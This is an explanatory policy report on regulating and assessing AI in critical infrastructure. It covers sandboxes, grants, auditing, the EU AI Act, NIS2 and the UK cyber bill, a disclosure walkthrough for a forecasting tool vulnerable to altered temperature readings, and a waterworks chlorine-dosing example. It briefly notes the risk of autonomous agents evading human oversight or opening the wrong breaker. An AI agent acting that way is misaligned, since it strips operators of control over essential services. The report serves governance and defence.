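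Under the EU AI Act, each member state must have at least one national sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone it. A developer agrees a testing plan with the authority and receives a report at the end, which it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act during the test, though the developer remains liable for any damage. Small companies can generally take part free of charge. Spain started early with a pilot, choosing 12 AI systems in 2025, and later published guides to complying with the Act. The EU's scheme offers participants more than Ofgem's, which provides no approval or evidence of compliance.

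Britain's planned sandbox for AI cyber defence, part of the National Cyber Shield, is at a much earlier stage. HM Treasury announced only "scoping" work and gave no participants or starting date. The AI agents would detect, analyse and respond to attacks, according to NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026). Specialists could still influence important choices, such as whether an agent may disconnect industrial equipment without a person's approval.

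| Scheme | Who can take part | What they test | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA AI Live Testing | Selected financial and technology firms | AI in live markets | Examples in guidance; evaluation due in early 2027 |
| Ofgem AI Reg Lab | Licensees and their partners | Real or hypothetical uses, through discussion | Six general lessons from July 2026 |
| Ofgem technical sandbox | Led by energy companies and operators, with outside partners | AI separated from live systems | None; lessons due by the end of 2027 |
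| EU AI Act sandboxes | Developers accepted by a national authority | AI systems, usually before sale | Guides from Spain's pilot |
| UK cyber defence sandbox | Undecided | Agents that defend networks | None |

The British government also plans an AI Growth Lab, which would cover the whole economy and require a new law. Ofgem expects the lab to allow temporary changes to rules that block a trial. The technical sandbox cannot allow such changes, but Ofgem's older Energy Regulation Sandbox can for live trials.

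### Publicly funded research

Grants are the main way for outside researchers to be paid for this work while keeping their independence. AISI has run three programmes.

| Programme | Initial size | Award | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | £8.5 million, including £4 million in the first round | Up to £200,000 | Researchers based in Britain, with partners abroad |
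| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million | Up to £200,000 | Researchers and non-profit bodies worldwide |
| Alignment Project (2025) | More than £15 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide |

The Challenge Fund is the most relevant to infrastructure. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers named the protection of critical systems as an aim and gave energy grids, healthcare and financial markets as examples. They did not reserve any of the money for these sectors. If every project received the maximum grant, the fund would pay for 25. AISI promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks of the fund opening, which is fast for a research grant.

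The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which AISI ran with the national research funder UKRI, funded research on AI's effects on society, including unexpected failures in finance. They suited researchers who study how a whole sector might fail. The Alignment Project is less related to an energy company's daily concerns. It funds research on keeping AI systems from taking harmful actions, and its priorities include cryptography and cognitive science, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025). By February 2026, the project had made about 60 awards.

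The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grants but does not break the total down by sector, so it is difficult to tell how much of this money has reached infrastructure. A list of projects, their partners and their results would show whether operators are using the research.

Some of the Alignment Project's funding comes from companies with an interest in the results. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI models and computing power, helped to fund the project from the start, and OpenAI joined later. Their money pays for research that might not otherwise happen, but AISI should be able to fund work that embarrasses either company. It could protect that freedom by keeping donors out of project selection and letting researchers publish without the donors' consent.

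Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because this could overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. Reviewing proposals takes staff away from testing, but grants reach specialists who would never join the civil service, including engineers who know a particular kind of power station. AISI could leave grant administration to UKRI and use its own staff mainly to choose the research questions.

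### Third-party assurance

Specialists can do paid assurance work, in which an operator or supplier hires an outside firm to check an AI system. A regulator may take the firm's findings into account. The work can range from reading documents to red teaming, and can take days or continue for as long as the system runs.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as enough evidence. Ofgem says there is no single agreed definition of AI assurance, and in early discussions with the energy sector it found no shared view of what evidence is sufficient. Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor can use the standard to check that a power company assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, but the certificate does not show that the company's demand forecast will be accurate in a heatwave.

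Clients also need to know which auditors are competent. Accreditation helps by having a separate body assess the auditors. In Britain, that body is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then certify the firms that meet them. They would like domestic firms to do the most sensitive work. The government has also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

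The proposal to certify AI auditors is attractive because few operators can judge an auditor for themselves. But AISI would need a wider mandate, and certification would mean little until there was agreement on how to test a grid forecast well. If the largest assurance firms wrote the first requirements, they might also base them on what they already sell. It would be safer to start with one use of AI, and have operators and academics run the same trial tests, than to write a general scheme.

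An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to be lenient. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can partly address this problem by requiring a firm to pay for a report by an independent "skilled person", whom the regulator can choose itself. An energy regulator could use a similar arrangement for AI systems whose failure would be serious.

Regulators also need to watch for conflicts of interest among their contractors. Advai helps the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with live testing and also sells assurance services to companies, so a bank might hire it in the hope of pleasing the regulator. The FCA could reduce Advai's advantage over competitors by publishing the test methods for them to use.

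### Conflicts of interest among outside advisers

The person who understands a grid model best may have built it or may work for a competitor. Regulators would lose a lot of knowledge if they excluded everyone with an interest. It is usually better to let these people explain the technology, while publishing their interests and keeping them out of decisions that affect their income.

Formal advisory committees already have rules to guard against conflicts of interest. British scientific advisory committees are expected to keep a public register of members' interests. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership and mostly open meetings, but it does not apply when an official phones a single expert. The AI Security Institute says its advisory board is made up of leaders in national security and machine learning, such as Yoshua Bengio, but does not list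 their interests alongside that description. A public register of those interests would be an easy improvement.

Respondents to an Ofgem consultation raised the same concern, asking the regulator to manage conflicts of interest in the steering group for its technical sandbox. Ofgem promised to set out roles and responsibilities before the pilot began.

### Sharing information about threats

Operators often learn about an attack only when it reaches them, even if a neighbouring company saw it the week before. American industries deal with this through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which collect warnings from their members and pass them on. The electricity and banking industries each have one.

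The Trump administration's AI Action Plan would create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for AI-enabled attacks and vulnerabilities. According to IFP, the Department of Homeland Security would run it with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its members would be operators such as banks and utilities, so a researcher would probably contribute through an employer or a supplier.

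When IFP estimated the cost of CAISI's work in 2026, the AI-ISAC was still a plan. The White House's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds does a related job, but it can't fully replace an AI-ISAC, because operators also need to hear about attacks that exploit no new flaw, such as a convincing fake call to a control room.

Companies may stay silent if they expect a report to lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The electricity centre belongs to the organisation that enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, so that organisation keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff. An AI centre would need a similar separation, and would have to remove victims' names before sending out alerts. It should also publish how many warnings it sent and how quickly, so that members can judge whether their reports were worth the effort.

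### A worked example: a forecasting tool that can be manipulated

Suppose a university researcher studies a tool that several utilities use to forecast electricity demand. She finds that small changes to its temperature readings can lower the forecast by 5%. On an evening when demand is 10,000 megawatts, the utilities would be 500 megawatts short, about the output of a medium-sized gas-fired power station. They keep reserves for forecasting errors, but an attacker could choose a day when reserves are low.

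A specialist who suspects a problem in an AI tool should confirm it on her own copy or in a test environment that its owner has allowed her to use. Testing on a working utility could cause the harm she wants to prevent. Unauthorised access can also be a crime, even for someone with good intentions.

| When | Whom to tell | Evidence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as she has confirmed it | The supplier's security contact | Version, altered readings, steps to repeat the test, size of the error, access an attacker would need | Encrypted message; proposed publication date |
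| Within about a week, or the same day if someone is using the flaw | The NCSC in Britain or CISA in the United States | The full report, known customers and the supplier's reply | Limits on who may receive it |
| Once there is a way to reduce the risk | The utilities, through the supplier or the agency | Warning signs and temporary protection, without the attack method | For those who need it to protect their systems |
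| At the same time | The sector regulator, such as Ofgem | A one-page summary of the tool, the possible effect and the state of the repair | Marked confidential |
| After the repair or an agreed deadline | The public | Affected versions, the general problem and the remedy | Details that would help an attacker held back |

The researcher tells the supplier first because it can repair the tool and knows who uses it. If she told one utility first, that company could protect itself while the others remained exposed, and each additional utility she told would make a leak more likely. If she is working for a utility under contract, she would normally report to its security team, which should then contact the supplier.

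A national cybersecurity agency is useful if the supplier is slow or denies the problem. Suppliers are quite likely to deny problems with AI, because the code may contain no error in the usual sense and the tool handles the readings it receives as its designers intended. The researcher therefore needs to show the effect on the grid as well as the odd output. In the United States, CISA coordinates reports about industrial products and may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach an unresponsive supplier. In Britain, the NCSC's public reporting service is mainly for flaws in the government's own online services, but the agency has contacts among the country's operators.

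Ofgem needs to know that several companies may make the same mistake on the same evening, but it does not need the attack method. Frontier Economics pointed out in its response to Ofgem that no individual firm can identify problems caused by several firms sharing a model, data source or supplier. Ofgem could ask every licensee whether it uses the tool, but it has much less power over the supplier, which probably does not hold an energy licence. Ofgem is also subject to freedom of information law, so marking the researcher's summary confidential helps but does not guarantee that it will stay secret.

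If the weakness is in a general-purpose model that the tool relies on, she should also tell the model's developer and AISI or CAISI. The institutes can offer little help with an ordinary forecasting model.

A supplier may offer a researcher a reward for keeping quiet about a flaw she has found. Payment is fair, since the work could take weeks, but she should not sign an agreement that stops her from telling the authorities or from ever publishing. A better agreement would set a publication date, often 45 or 90 days away, and allow an extension while the supplier is making progress on a fix. It should also include a promise not to sue her for research done in good faith.

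Before the repair arrives, the utilities can reduce the danger by comparing the temperature readings with a second source and having a person check any sudden change in the forecast. Updating a forecasting tool is usually easier than updating a controller, because the plant can keep running. But a utility still has to test the new version against past demand before relying on it, so before publishing the details, the researcher should ask the supplier how many customers have installed the repair.

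## What does the law require of AI in critical infrastructure?

Location largely determines whether a supplier must repair a faulty AI tool and whether a utility must report it. The European Union's AI law classes some uses in infrastructure as high-risk. Britain relies on cybersecurity law, which Parliament is updating. In the United States, most duties come from each sector's own rules.

### Which systems are high-risk in the EU?

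Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public telecoms networks. The entry does not include banks or hospitals, though other parts of the Act cover some of the AI they use.

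*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that a system used in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it is also a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A model that plans routes for a water company's repair vans would not qualify.

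The preamble's description fits an alarm better than a controller. A water plant cannot run without its chlorine controller, so an AI system that sets the dose might fall outside the category, although it could do more harm than a pressure monitor. The definition that legislators adopted in 2024 is wider and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Definitions carry more legal weight than preambles, so the supplier of an AI chlorine controller should probably treat it as high-risk.

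Components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. A supplier can also argue that its system poses no significant risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The supplier must document this argument before selling the system.

### Who has to do what under the AI Act?

The Act places most obligations on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The company that uses the system is the "deployer", which in critical infrastructure is usually the operator.

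| Stage | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, assess the system against the Act | Give trained staff the authority to oversee the system |
| During use | Monitor performance and keep the documentation up to date | Follow the instructions, check the input data it controls, keep logs for at least six months |
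| After a fault | Correct, disable or withdraw the system, and report serious incidents | Stop using a dangerous system, and tell the provider and the authorities |

For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body to check it. National authorities can inspect the paperwork later. The provider or the company using the system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

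None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council of the EU gave final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. Some other parts of the amended Act, on prohibited uses and synthetic content, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

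The delay matters more for infrastructure than for most software. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems put on the market before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator that installs an AI pressure monitor in November 2027 and keeps it for 20 years could avoid the high-risk rules until 2047. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually, but many energy and water companies are private. The exemption also gives operators a reason to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

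DLA Piper, another law firm, advises companies that they still have to classify and document their systems and agree on responsibilities in contracts. This advice is sensible for an operator buying equipment now, because the operator will struggle to get training data and test records from a supplier years after signing the contract.

### The EU's cybersecurity rules

The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, already applies. It covers far more sectors than the AI Act's critical infrastructure category, including health, waste water and public administration, but mostly exempts small companies. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and several missed the deadline.

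NIS2 requires operators to manage the risks to their computer systems. They have to control access, plan for recovery, deal with vulnerabilities and check the security of their suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable if the operator breaks the rules. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

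The NIS2 directive requires operators to protect the AI systems on their networks, but it sets no specific tests for AI. It also counts accidents as incidents if they compromise data or services. If a supplier's faulty update to a forecasting model disrupts the electricity supply, the utility may have to report the disruption even though there was no attack. An inaccurate forecast alone probably would not count as an incident.

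Makers of digital products have their own duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, Woollacott (2026) describes the timeline for these reports as tighter. Most of the Act's other requirements, including secure design, start in December 2027.

### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

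Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main cross-sector law for operators is the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU directive that preceded NIS2. They cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, a minister told Parliament in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Operators must take proportionate measures to secure the systems their services depend on.

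The Bill would extend these rules to data centres and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances, such as car chargers and heating systems, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. That is about 43,000 home car chargers at 7 kilowatts each. If a faulty AI system switched them all on at once, the effect on the grid would be like losing a small power station.

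Regulators could also designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly. The government's examples are companies that supply diagnostics to the health service or chemicals to water companies. An AI supplier could presumably qualify if enough operators relied on it.

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025. It passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and reached its Lords committee stage on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, so many of the new duties will not start as soon as the Bill becomes law.

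In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment to the Bill that would have required incident reports to state whether an AI system had failed in a way "not previously observed in the relevant sector", even if someone had prevented the damage. He withdrew it after the minister defended the Bill as technology-agnostic, meaning that it applies equally to every kind of software. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records the debate. By July senior lawmakers were warning that the Bill did not deal with AI effectively, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*.

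A technology-agnostic law covers an AI system that an intruder has hacked. It less clearly covers an operator's own AI agent that uses a valid password to open the wrong circuit breaker, because nobody has broken in and every computer may be working normally. The same uncertainty applies to a near miss, where an engineer stops the agent in time.

On 12 October the government said that it would consider these problems through the Bill and the wider rules. The Cabinet Office named loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, as one of them, and promised to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) argued that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks.

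A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The proposal therefore does not yet define a reportable near miss for operators.

The new clause may reach well beyond operators. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, the clause could provide the legal access to models that AISI lacks, at least for companies that do business in Britain. The objection to its breadth is a good one, though, because Parliament would grant the power before seeing the detailed rules.

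*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Some peers wanted emergency powers to shut such systems down, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A shutdown order could itself cause harm if, for example, a grid company relied on the banned model and had no way to run without it. Any such power should therefore come with a duty on infrastructure operators to keep a working fallback.

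### Why American duties come from sector rules

The US Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety in infrastructure. Instead, it has given separate agencies authority over particular industries, and states regulate many local utilities. The power grid has mandatory reliability standards, major pipelines have cybersecurity rules from the Transportation Security Administration, and banks have their own supervisors. CISA works with all of them, but it can issue binding cybersecurity directives only to civilian government agencies and generally not to private operators.

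Existing law leaves gaps, as in the water sector. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, and the EPA withdrew the instruction within the year. A rule on AI in water treatment could face the same objection unless Congress first gave the agency the power to make it.

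Incident reporting is the main exception. A 2022 law will require many operators across all sectors to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement begins only when CISA's rule takes effect, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for writing it.

The Biden administration tried to cover AI in all sectors through voluntary guidance. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework dividing responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department asked developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators to be open about their use of AI and share information about how well it performed. An advisory board that included the heads of leading AI companies helped write the framework.

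The framework had little time to be adopted before January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. No single document replaced the framework. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed better sharing of threat information, and that December CISA and agencies in allied countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses how a newer executive order could change funding and security standards for essential services. An order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot give them powers over private companies if Congress has withheld those powers.

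Much of the current policy is persuasion. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents in their infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). That month, the commentary *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) called for clear accountability and safeguards against the risks of autonomous AI.

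Voluntary guidance works better when someone helps operators follow it, and CISA is less able to do that than it was. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and cut back its help to operators. CISA is also absent from the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could cause the task force to stumble in its work with operators.

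### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, including frontier models, data centres and specialised chips. The group argues that many services now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centres in the past year.

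Designation would mostly bring help, because companies in a recognised sector can get threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack, often free. It would not require an AI developer to test its models or make them reliable enough for a power station. It might bring more AI companies under the 2022 reporting law, which is tied to the recognised sectors, although some AI companies arguably belong to the information technology sector already.

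Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to be treated as critical infrastructure one day, either as a new sector or within an existing one. But he said the space and cloud industries have made similar requests, and he predicted that agencies would fight over which would lead. The report favours CISA as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and works across government, though the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in the Trump administration's AI policy.

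The report is right about the shared dependence, but its proposal would entitle some of the world's richest companies to CISA's free services while CISA is cutting its help to existing sectors. A small water utility is far less able to pay for its own protection. If Congress designates AI, it should at least fund the extra work and require developers to warn operators promptly about outages and security flaws.

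### Three borderline cases

The table shows how these laws apply to a model that advises a human controller, a model that detects intrusions, and a general-purpose model that an operator accesses through a supplier.

| System | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a human controller | Provider and operator under the AI Act from December 2027, if it has a safety function; operator under NIS2 now | Operator, for security under the NIS Regulations and for performance under sector rules | Operator, under any sector rules |
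| Intrusion detector | Operator under NIS2; maker under the Cyber Resilience Act | Operator; under the Bill, also a managed service provider that runs it | Operator, under any sector rules |
| General-purpose model through a supplier | Supplier as provider, if it sells the product for a safety use; operator under NIS2 | Operator; supplier if the Bill covers its service or a regulator designates it | Operator, which has to bind the supplier by contract |

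An advisory model can still fall under the AI Act even if a person decides whether to act on its advice. For example, if a model warns that a gas pipe is close to bursting and the controller has only a minute to respond, the controller has no time to check the warning independently, so the model clearly influences the decision. The case for exemption is much stronger for a model that drafts next month's maintenance plan for engineers to review.

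The intrusion detector falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category because it is intended solely for cybersecurity, however much damage it could do. A detector that only raises alerts is fairly harmless, but one that automatically disconnects a suspicious controller could stop a pump. NIS2 still requires the operator to manage that risk. If the supplier also sells the detector to spot dangerous equipment faults, it is no longer solely for cybersecurity and may become high-risk.

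Responsibility for a general-purpose model can shift to another company when the model is put to a new use, even if the software stays the same. A supplier that builds the model into a pressure monitor becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the model's developer has to give the supplier technical documentation. But if an operator uses an ordinary chatbot as a safety monitor, the operator becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. An engineer could set this up in an afternoon without realising that it makes the operator a provider, so operators need a rule about who may connect a model to safety equipment.

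British law is less settled on this case. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment meant to find out whether generative AI models count as a digital service under the Bill. If they do not, a regulator would have to designate the developer as a critical supplier before regulating it directly. Until then, the operator is responsible for a model it cannot inspect, and a small operator is unlikely to win better contract terms from a large developer.

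### Binding rules or voluntary guidance?

Companies' most concrete complaint is that the rules overlap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that AI agents can fall under the AI Act, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and data protection law, depending on what they do and who uses them. In *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, Flack (2026) describes security chiefs who have to follow British and EU rules at the same time. Flack is a partner at a security consultancy, which may benefit from the complexity, but the reporting deadlines support the complaint.

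| Law | Who reports | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Operator | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product maker | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | Since September 2026 |
| AI Act | Provider, after the operator informs it | 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, usually 15 days for other serious incidents | From December 2027 |
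| UK Bill | Operator or regulated supplier | Notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Before Parliament |
| US law of 2022 | Operator | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments | Depends on CISA's rule |

Suppose that in 2028 an attacker exploits a flaw in an AI pressure monitor and cuts off a European city's water. The water company would have to report the incident under NIS2, and the monitor's maker would have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. The maker might also have to report under the AI Act, though that Act reduces the duty for companies with equivalent obligations under other laws. The engineers trying to restore the water would also be supplying facts for these reports. A single form sent to every authority would remove much of the burden without weakening the duty to report, and the European Commission proposed a single reporting point in November 2025.

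Guidance is also faster to write than law, which matters for AI agents because a detailed law on them from 2021 would be out of date by now. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its infrastructure duties will start more than six and a half years later. The NCSC had already published advice on AI agents by August 2026, recommending isolated environments, human oversight and tight limits on access, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). Guidance from the United States and allied countries advises organisations to start with small, low-risk tasks and states that a human remains accountable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

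The companies that most need voluntary rules can ignore them. This is especially true of incident reporting, because a company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment while other companies get most of the benefit. There is therefore a strong case for making reporting mandatory, but a weaker one for writing particular AI tests into law, because the tests change quickly and a pump controller needs different ones from a demand forecast. A law can require the operator to show that its system is safe enough and leave the methods to guidance that regulators update.

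Even a binding duty needs enforcement. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)* records an MP telling Ofgem and the data protection regulator, during evidence on the Bill, that some in industry were concerned about low levels of reporting and enforcement under the existing regulations. As introduced, the Bill would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum will have little effect on how operators use AI if their regulator has nobody who can tell whether a bad outcome was due to a flawed model or to chance.

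## How is an AI system assessed before it runs in critical infrastructure?

Most laws that cover operators require them to manage their risks but let them choose the tests. Engineers therefore rely on official guidance and industrial standards, and they work in a fairly settled order. They define what the AI system is for, trace the worst it could do, consider who might attack it, check its data and suppliers, and test it. They then restrict it, prove that the plant can run without it, and try it alongside the existing process before anyone approves it.

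A hypothetical waterworks can illustrate the assessment. It treats 50 million litres of river water a day for about 250,000 people. Every 15 minutes, a predictive model recommends a chlorine dose based on the water's flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness. An operator in the control room accepts or changes the recommendation. A separate controller, which contains no AI, blocks any dose below 1 or above 3 milligrams per litre (mg/L). A real waterworks would set its own figures.

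### The 2025 guidance and NIST's drafts

The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which has four principles. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other bodies, including Britain's NCSC.

The agencies first ask operators to understand AI, including how a model loses accuracy as conditions change and how staff lose manual skills when they rely on AI. The second principle is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an older technology may do the job with less risk. Operators should then set up governance and assurance by deciding who is responsible for the system and testing it in stages. The last principle is to build in oversight and failsafes so that the plant stays safe when the AI system fails.

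In their firmest advice, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They expect predictive models to be used close to the equipment and language models mostly in business networks. The chlorine model fits this pattern.

The guidance is voluntary, and it is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding how safe a system must be. In its worked example, a fictional operator wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets precise commercial targets, such as 25% less downtime, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

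NIST is working on more detailed advice. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out plans to adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to infrastructure. It lists requirements that office software rarely has to meet, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) and graceful degradation (performance declines gradually instead of collapsing). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision whose comment period closed on 30 November, adds water systems to the sectors it introduces.

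### What the safety standards assume

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university textbook chapter, that these systems detect a hazardous situation and act to restore a safe state. For example, a sensor might shut a valve before a tank overflows. Engineers analyse the risk and give each protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Higher levels require a lower probability of failure and stricter development methods.

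IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently. Valves and sensors wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. A software bug is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring such failures as if they were random is infeasible and would not uncover the design faults behind them. The standard therefore relies on a disciplined development process in which people specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result.

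That approach does not work well for a learned model. Nobody writes the rule that links cloudy water to a chlorine dose; the model learns it from past data. A reviewer can print out every number in the model and still not find the part that handles storms. Retraining on another year of data can also change the model's behaviour in conditions where the old version worked well.

Engineers had similar worries when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays in the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, they found software less transparent than relays and feared that faults could stay hidden for years. Industry responded with better methods and published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Standards may catch up with learned models too, but engineers cannot read a learned model's logic the way they could read a controller's code.

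The standard's draft third edition divides AI software into three classes, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Roughly, existing methods are enough to check class I, class II needs additional ones, and nobody yet has adequate methods for class III. The draft applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with a new specification, TS 22440. Part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed its comment period.

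Operators can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the model out of the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from AI-controlled equipment guarded by a conventional safety function. At the waterworks, a conventional controller guards the AI system, so engineers can apply IEC 61508 to the controller as usual.

### What the security standard assumes

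IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider deliberate attacks when they analyse hazards, but refers them to IEC 62443 for the defences. Under IEC 62443, an operator divides its plant into zones, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a security level from 1 to 4 according to the attacker the zone has to withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 covers skilled attackers with extensive resources.

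These levels are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest this is becoming less true. An operator that chose level 2 because it expected no sophisticated attacker to target a small waterworks should probably reconsider that choice.

The standard also mainly covers who and what may connect to a zone. A false temperature reading from an approved sensor, sent over an approved connection in the correct format, would mislead the model without breaking any access rule.

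### Defining the use and the worst outcome

The waterworks starts with a written description of what the model may do. The model recommends doses for water from one river, within stated ranges of temperature, flow and cloudiness. An operator decides whether to follow the recommendations, and the model does not control the pump. The description should also state when the model must not be used, for example after a chemical spill upstream. Without these limits, test results mean little because nobody can tell which conditions the tests had to cover.

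Engineers then work out what a wrong dose would do. Too much chlorine makes water smell and taste unpleasant and can irritate the eyes and stomach. But an overdose would be fairly harmless, because the controller's upper limit is 3 mg/L, below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5 mg/L for drinking water.

Too little chlorine is much more dangerous. In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure entered a well in Walkerton, Ontario, and the chlorine dose was too low to kill them. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. For years, the operators had failed to take proper chlorine readings and had entered false ones in the log. The public inquiry concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak.

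Walkerton also shows that the existing process can be bad. The waterworks should compare the model with the way its staff actually choose doses, including on night shifts and holidays, rather than with a perfect operator. If the model would make the water safer, delaying it is also a risk to public health.

### Threats, data and suppliers

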